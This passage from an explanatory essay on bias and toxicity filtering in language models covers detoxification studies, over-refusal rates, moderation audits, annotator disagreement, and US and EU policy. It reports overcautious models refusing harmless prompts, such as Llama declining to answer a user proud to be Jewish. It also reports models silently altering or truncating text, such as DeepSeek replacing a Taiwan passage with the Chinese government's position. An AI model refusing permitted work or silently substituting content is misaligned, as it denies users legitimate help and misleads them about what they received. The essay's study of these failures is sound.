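Neutral rewriting suits a job advert that says "chairman", but in testimony it can remove the very thing the writer is complaining about. Rewriting does the most damage in this case because the result reads so smoothly that the writer may not notice anything is missing, as she would if the text were blocked.

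Comedians have also complained about moderation. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians using language models, one participant said that a model wouldn't write dark material because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Another wanted less moderation because writers moderate themselves by leaving out the bad lines. That is a good argument for moderating less when a writer will revise the draft, but a weaker one when the text goes straight to the public.

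### Detoxified models in 2021

Filtering can also make a model worse at writing about some groups or in their dialects. The main experiments date from 2021, when researchers were trying to "detoxify" models that only continued a piece of text.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed web pages with high Perspective scores from the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The strictest setting kept only 22% of the pages. They also tried an output filter that generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low.

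With harmless prompts, the chance that Perspective would score at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to 17% with the strictest data filter, 5% with the output filter and 1% with both. Human raters also found the text less toxic, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations that still had very high scores to be harmless. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Pushing the scores lower might therefore have removed mostly harmless text.

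The team then measured the models' loss on text about different groups. Loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

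Filtering the training data also widened the gap between dialects, which was worse to begin with. The original model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, equivalent to perplexities (e raised to the loss) of about 252 and 118.

Loss is a poor test of an output filter, however. By the formula for the blocked nurse stories, a filter that passes text x with probability a(x) changes p(x) to p(x) · a(x) / Z. Since Z, the share of all texts that pass, can't be more than 1, the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

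−ln a(x) / n.

Even if a filter blocks 99% of texts about actresses, the loss per token on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046, which is tiny compared with a loss of 3.4. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that the small, similar increases they measured for their own output filter do not prove that it treated every group alike.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger effects in GPT-2. They tested the early steering method that shifts a model's internal activations towards a better classifier score. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also tested a method that steers GPT-2 with a second, smaller model. At its strongest setting, GPT-2's perplexity was almost 400 times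 as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, compared with about three times as high without steering.

The team also asked people to compare continuations of the same tweets in White-aligned English and African American English. In one tweet, the speaker confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. The steered model continued the White-aligned version with "in order to get him to leave me alone". It continued the African American English version with "in heaven and he was like", which was off topic. All the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect might have to switch to White-aligned English to get useful answers.

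Some of the damage came from training the methods on forum comments and testing them on tweets. The rest probably came from the toxicity labels, because annotators often mislabel African American English as toxic and many toxic comments attack minorities.

### Refusals by newer models

Studies of newer models mostly count refusals, but a model can answer every request from a speaker of African American English and still write the dialect badly. So neither the 2021 results nor low refusal rates show how well current models handle dialect.

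Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with public weights. These are results for four of the smaller ones on a collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that look risky:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
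| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two columns was −0.03, so models that refused harmless prompts more often were not generally safer. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures. At least some of the lost expression was therefore unnecessary.

Identity terms still led some models to refuse harmless prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When a user wrote "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish", Llama 3 8B declined to reply on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. The models also protect some groups less than others. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study.

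Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests even without a filter. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of requests used in training. For example, they turned a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into a question about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on only harmful examples, it refused all of them. When training gave most of the weight to ordinary harmless examples, it still refused 71%. The model had learned to associate the harmless wording with refusal, much as earlier classifiers associated "gay" with abuse. Training on harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones reduced these refusals.

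### Television scripts

Popular television is a useful test of over-blocking because broadcasters and audiences have already accepted it. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues collected summaries of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular US shows. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from the summaries, then ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint on those scripts and on 81 real ones.

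The endpoint flagged 69% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's and 17.2% of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which warns only that a programme may be unsuitable for younger children. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* reports that when the team asked ChatGPT for a script based on a *Game of Thrones* episode, ChatGPT displayed a red policy warning instead.

The gap in flag rates between real and generated scripts may be due more to length than to content. Real scripts averaged about 11,700 words, while generated ones averaged 576 in a pilot test. If each stretch of 576 words had an independent 18.6% chance of triggering a flag, a full-length script would trigger at least one 98% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since the endpoint may not work that way.

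Most of the flags were for violence, and scores for hate were very low. The audit therefore shows how a general safety filter limits expression, not how a bias filter does. Both filters can still restrict the same story, since a drama about a racist attack needs both the violence and the racism.

Counting flags also misses some of the lost expression. GPT-4's scripts triggered fewer flags than the detailed summaries they were based on, which suggests that GPT-4 had toned down the plots. OpenAI replaced the endpoint's model within weeks of the audit, and early tests of the new version gave quite different results, so the audit's percentages describe only the old version.

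### Changes in what models refuse

A single audit can't detect a change in policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. The system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and runs OpenAI's moderation endpoint on the pages directly.

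In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Most of the difference comes from refusals that gave the length of the page as a reason. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's, and without them the rates are roughly 1.2% and 1.1%. Length may not always have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

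Some refusal rates rose without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. Each topic had about ten pages, so these increases amount to only four pages and two pages.

To check whether the abortion result was due to chance, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen, several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular tests. They concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills that week, but the data show no link between the two.

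GPT-5 refused to repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained derogatory stereotypes, and offered a neutral summary instead. That summary would be useless to a student who wanted to quote the stereotypes in an essay against them, but the response at least disclosed the substitution. In other cases, models' responses accepted the request but stopped partway through the page. DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. Dai and colleagues consider these silent changes especially worrying because users may not notice them.

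Both OpenAI models are now old, and few people need a chatbot to recite Wikipedia. But translating, editing and quoting also require a model to reproduce words it might otherwise avoid.

### When strict limits make sense

Leaving text unfiltered can also silence people. Dai and colleagues mention platforms where unmoderated harassment drove out marginalised users, and Facebook's failure to moderate posts that contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users' Engagement* (2024) describes an experiment in Romania that tested whether hateful Facebook posts about Roma people affect readers' willingness to respond. Its subtitle gives the result as "A Silencing Effect".

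These examples concern public posts, while a chatbot's reply usually has one reader. But a Muslim student who asks for help with an essay and receives a stereotype may stop asking. Filters can harm the same groups both by blocking acceptable text and by missing harmful text, which is why Mahomed and colleagues reject the idea that safety and free expression are opposites.

Some products can also have strict filters without losing much useful text. A bank's customer service chatbot has almost no legitimate use for a slur, so a short blocklist would rarely interfere with its work. Welbl and colleagues would also keep language models from using reclaimed slurs, though they accept that this would be wrong for some applications. A history tutor for schools is a harder case because its users are children, which is a reason for strict limits, but its subject includes slavery and genocide.

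The harm from a wrong block also depends on what the user can do next. If Gmail's Smart Compose withholds a pronoun, the user can quickly type it. A chatbot user whose story is blocked may have spent an hour working on the plot and may not be able to write the story without help.

Suppose a biased text does 1 unit of harm, wrongly blocking a suggestion does 0.05 and wrongly blocking a story does 3. Under the threshold rule, the developer should block a suggestion when the probability of bias is above 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%, but a story only when it is above 3 / 4, or 75%. The harm of failing to block a biased text also differs. If Smart Compose assumes, unasked, that an investor is a man, a hurried user might send the email without noticing, whereas a novelist who asks for a sexist foreman expects him to be sexist.

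## Who decides which wording counts as biased?

The threshold rule starts from the probability that a text is biased. Whether a text is biased depends on a reader's judgement, so nobody can check that probability as they would a forecast of rain. Every false-positive and false-negative rate measures how often a filter disagrees with labels that particular people gave under particular instructions.

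### How annotators and instructions shape the labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people of varied politics and backgrounds rated the toxicity of anti-Black posts, posts in African American English and vulgar posts. More conservative participants, and those who scored highest on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic. Since these differences run in opposite directions, a developer couldn't correct both by making the filter stricter or more lenient overall. These are associations, so they don't prove that politics caused the ratings.

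Many collections hide such differences behind a majority vote. Suppose 70% of people in one political camp and 40% in another would call a certain sentence biased. If a share *a* of a company's annotators belongs to the first camp, a randomly chosen annotator answers "biased" with probability

q = 0.4 + 0.3a,

and at least two out of three do so with probability 3q² − 2q³.

| Annotators from the first camp | Chance of the label "biased", 3 annotators | Chance of the label "biased", 101 annotators |
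|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | over 99% |
| 50% | 57% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 21% |

More annotators make the label more stable, but they also make it depend more on whom the company recruited.

Newer studies still find wide disagreement among annotators. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2022 to 2025 in which annotators' demographics and beliefs affected how they labelled contested cases. Annotators still disagreed when they were trained, as in the 2026 Twitter audit, and when they were recruited from the group concerned, as in the study of reclaimed slurs.

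The instructions given to annotators also affect which comments are labeled toxic. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. "Your cake recipe is garbage and I'm making it again tonight" is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away, so annotators could label it toxic even though it doesn't meet the public definition.

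Toxic comments may not actually make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. If hostility drives some readers away and holds the attention of others, no single label can describe its effect on everyone.

### Test items that measure something else

Annotators can agree about a sentence that is still a poor test of bias. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four datasets that researchers use to measure stereotyping: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. It was often unclear what the datasets were supposed to measure, and they relied on ambiguous ideas of stereotyping and on unstated assumptions.

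Take an invented pair, "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" and "Brazilians eat a lot of salmon". A model that prefers the first sentence may simply have learned something about fishing. Suppose 30% of a collection's pairs are like this and a model prefers the supposedly stereotypical sentence in 80% of them. If it has no bias, it will choose the stereotype in half of the sound pairs, and its overall score will be

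0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%.

An auditor would then report a bias that the model doesn't have.

The same fault can make a filter look worse than it is. If the collection labels every such sentence biased, a filter that catches 90% of the real stereotypes and allows the remarks about salmon will have a miss rate of 37%. The 2025 comparison in which Llama Guard missed so many stereotypes still used StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, so faulty items may account for some of those misses.

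### When one company's definition becomes the standard

For almost a decade, much of the research on toxic language relied on Jigsaw's definition. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 18 critiqued it and 83 tested it. The other 140 used it as a tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Perspective was free, fast and backed by Google, and using a shared tool made results easier to compare.

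The results were less comparable than they looked, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving researchers version numbers or a log of changes. In 2023, researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. When the researchers rescored the same outputs from 37 language models on a well-known toxicity test, the models' ranking also changed. Jigsaw had good reason to update Perspective, because slurs and coded insults change, but researchers needed a way to keep using the old version.

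A second problem arose because researchers used Perspective at several stages of the same work. They used it to label examples for training new classifiers and steering methods, to filter language models' training text, and then to grade the results. An invented example shows how this can reward a mistake. Two models each write 1,000 replies, 20 of them toxic, and the grading tool catches 15 of the 20 for each model. The tool also wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies that mention gay people. Model A writes 100 such replies, but Model B writes only 10, because the same tool removed most text about gay people from its training data. The tool therefore wrongly flags 30 of these replies from Model A and 3 from Model B, which makes Model B look less toxic.

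| | Toxic replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 30 | 4.5% |
| Model B | 15 | 3 | 1.8% |

Model B appears much safer, although both models wrote the same number of toxic replies. A grader with different faults, or a panel of people, would be more likely to expose the error.

Hartmann and colleagues also give reasons not to single out Perspective for criticism. Jigsaw published its own evidence of bias, which few companies do, and Perspective outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in real-world tests, though it still did badly. Closed competitors may have worse faults that outsiders can't examine. They argue for publicly governed tools but don't build or test one, so their evidence for the problem is stronger than their evidence for this solution.

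### The developer's policy

Guard models that accept a written policy make it easier to replace Jigsaw's definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt, usually the product's developer, then chooses the definition.

The developer knows whether the product is a bank's chatbot or a tool for novelists, and can write exceptions for that use. A written policy also gives critics something specific to challenge. But the developer may keep it private or change it without notice, and has a commercial incentive to avoid embarrassment by blocking a controversial but useful reply rather than defending it. Publishing dated versions of the policy would at least let users and auditors tell when the rules had changed.

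### The affected community

Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity, though they don't expect consensus. They propose recording how judgements differ between groups of annotators and using a score that reflects how many people agree instead of how confident the model is.

Reporting annotators' judgments separately by group could change the result for a minority. Suppose 100 people judge a sentence about Muslims, and ten of them are Muslim. All ten Muslims and 30 of the other 90 call it biased. Those 40 votes fall short of a majority, so a majority vote labels the sentence harmless. Separate figures would show that 100% of the Muslim annotators objected, compared with 33% of the others.

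Someone must still decide how much weight each figure gets, and who can speak for a community whose members disagree. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that recording annotators' identities, and giving a filter information about who is speaking to whom, means collecting more personal data about people who may already be at risk. They add that their proposals reflect the priorities of researchers and may leave out those of the communities they want to involve.

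### The individual user

Developers could let users adjust the filter instead of choosing one standard for everyone. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with two thresholds. Their chatbot showed a reply if its highest-scoring phrase scored below 0.35 on Perspective and withheld it if that score was 0.7 or above. For scores in between, it told the user which phrases were flagged and their likely categories, then asked whether the user wanted to see the reply. Users who viewed it could then allow such phrases in future, keep filtering them or decide later.

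The participants were 30 volunteers from Google DeepMind, recruited from internal groups interested in responsible AI and the social effects of technology. Each had two conversations of up to ten minutes about identity with Chinchilla, an early language model. One conversation used the adjustable filter and the other used a fixed threshold of 0.35, in random order. The team excluded three people who failed an attention check.

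| Average | Fixed filter | Adjustable filter |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 24 | 21 |
| Times the filter was triggered | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 58.9 | 66.8 |

Participants chose to see the flagged reply every time the chatbot offered it. When it asked about later messages, they agreed to change the filter 68.3% of the time, declined 14.5% and otherwise put off the decision. The 95% interval for the gain in usability was 2.6 to 13.8 points.

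Yet people felt less in control with the adjustable filter. They agreed less strongly that the chatbot let them modify its responses, by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that the choices raised expectations that the chatbot failed to meet, since participants could release a reply but couldn't change its content.

The setup of the comparison also favoured the adjustable filter. The team set the lower threshold at 0.35 so that participants would often see the new questions, and the fixed filter blocked everything above that threshold. A fixed filter with a threshold of 0.7 might have been just as pleasant to use. The volunteers worked at a technology company, and the team didn't ask about their demographics, so the study can't show whether the design helps people who reclaim slurs.

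User control suits a novelist working on a private draft better than a manager writing references, because a biased reference harms the employee, not the manager. User control also does little about missed stereotypes. The chatbot asked only about phrases that Perspective had scored at 0.35 or more, so a polite stereotype with a lower score would appear without any question. The company still chose the scoring system and both thresholds.

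### The US government as a buyer

The US government has set its own standard for the language models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

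The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an ideology that distorts output. Its definition includes discrimination by race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and concepts such as unconscious bias. A rule that half the nurses a chatbot invents must be men could therefore count as DEI. The chatbot's developer might still comply by disclosing the rule, because the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by publishing system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

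The administration's case rests partly on failures that many opponents of the order would also call failures. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which happens when a fairness constraint ignores details that the request has already settled. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. This is unequal treatment on matched prompts, which is what fairness researchers look for when they test for bias. The order applies only to what the government buys, and it cautions against regulating how private customers' models work.

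In follow-up guidance issued in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Vendors must provide basic documentation and a way to report violations. An agency can also ask which outputs a vendor's filters restrict, what bias tests the vendor has run, and whether a reseller has added filters. The guidance expires after two years unless the government extends it.

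The principles were hard to turn into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, drafted a standard clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias, a protection that Perspective's users never had.

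According to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued its own contract templates the next day and told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomes the policy's push for nonpartisan models. But in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. She also accuses the administration of applying its standard selectively, because it expanded its use of xAI's Grok after her group and others reported that Grok had produced Holocaust denial talking points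 and claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports mixed reactions to the GSA's final clause. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, welcomed the removal of a requirement she considered unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause still leaves some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts did.

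### European rules

European Union law treats bias mainly as discrimination against people. EU directives prohibit sex and race discrimination in areas such as employment and access to services. They also cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

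Under this approach, the use of a text matters more than the ideas behind it. A hospital that publishes an advert assuming the nurse will be a woman could face a discrimination complaint, while a short story about a female nurse is unlikely to cause one. These rules have the strength of focusing on identifiable harm to people, but they give developers little guidance on stereotypes in fiction or general conversation, and they contain no list of biased phrases. The laws still depend on annotators and definitions because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, both presuppose that someone can measure harmful content.

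European and American demands can overlap, since both oppose discrimination by race or sex. They could conflict if a developer adjusted how often groups appear in a model's output to reduce a legal risk in Europe, and an American agency regarded the adjustment as ideological. The agency could learn of the adjustment from the vendor, because Vought says agencies may ask vendors to disclose changes made to comply with other governments' regulations.

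### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Once people agree on the labels, researchers can measure whether a filter blocks more harmless text about one group than about others. They can also measure whether a model changed between two dates and whether toxic posts drive readers away. If the government states its standard precisely enough, they can test whether Grok meets it.

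Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people can agree that "Women bring such a gentle touch to management" is a compliment and a generalisation, but disagree about whether a chatbot should write it.

The argument over "woke AI" mixes questions of fact with questions of values. An image of George Washington as a Black man is inaccurate because historical records show that he was white. An invented nurse has no true gender, so how many invented nurses should be men depends on values.

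Annotators' disagreements can be mixed in the same way. Some may pass an anti-Black post because they don't recognise a coded insult, while others understand it but don't think it is serious enough to flag. A developer can explain the insult to both groups and ask them to rate the post again. If their ratings converge, they probably disagreed because some lacked information. If they don't, collecting more labels won't produce a correct answer, and the developer has to choose whose judgement the filter will follow.
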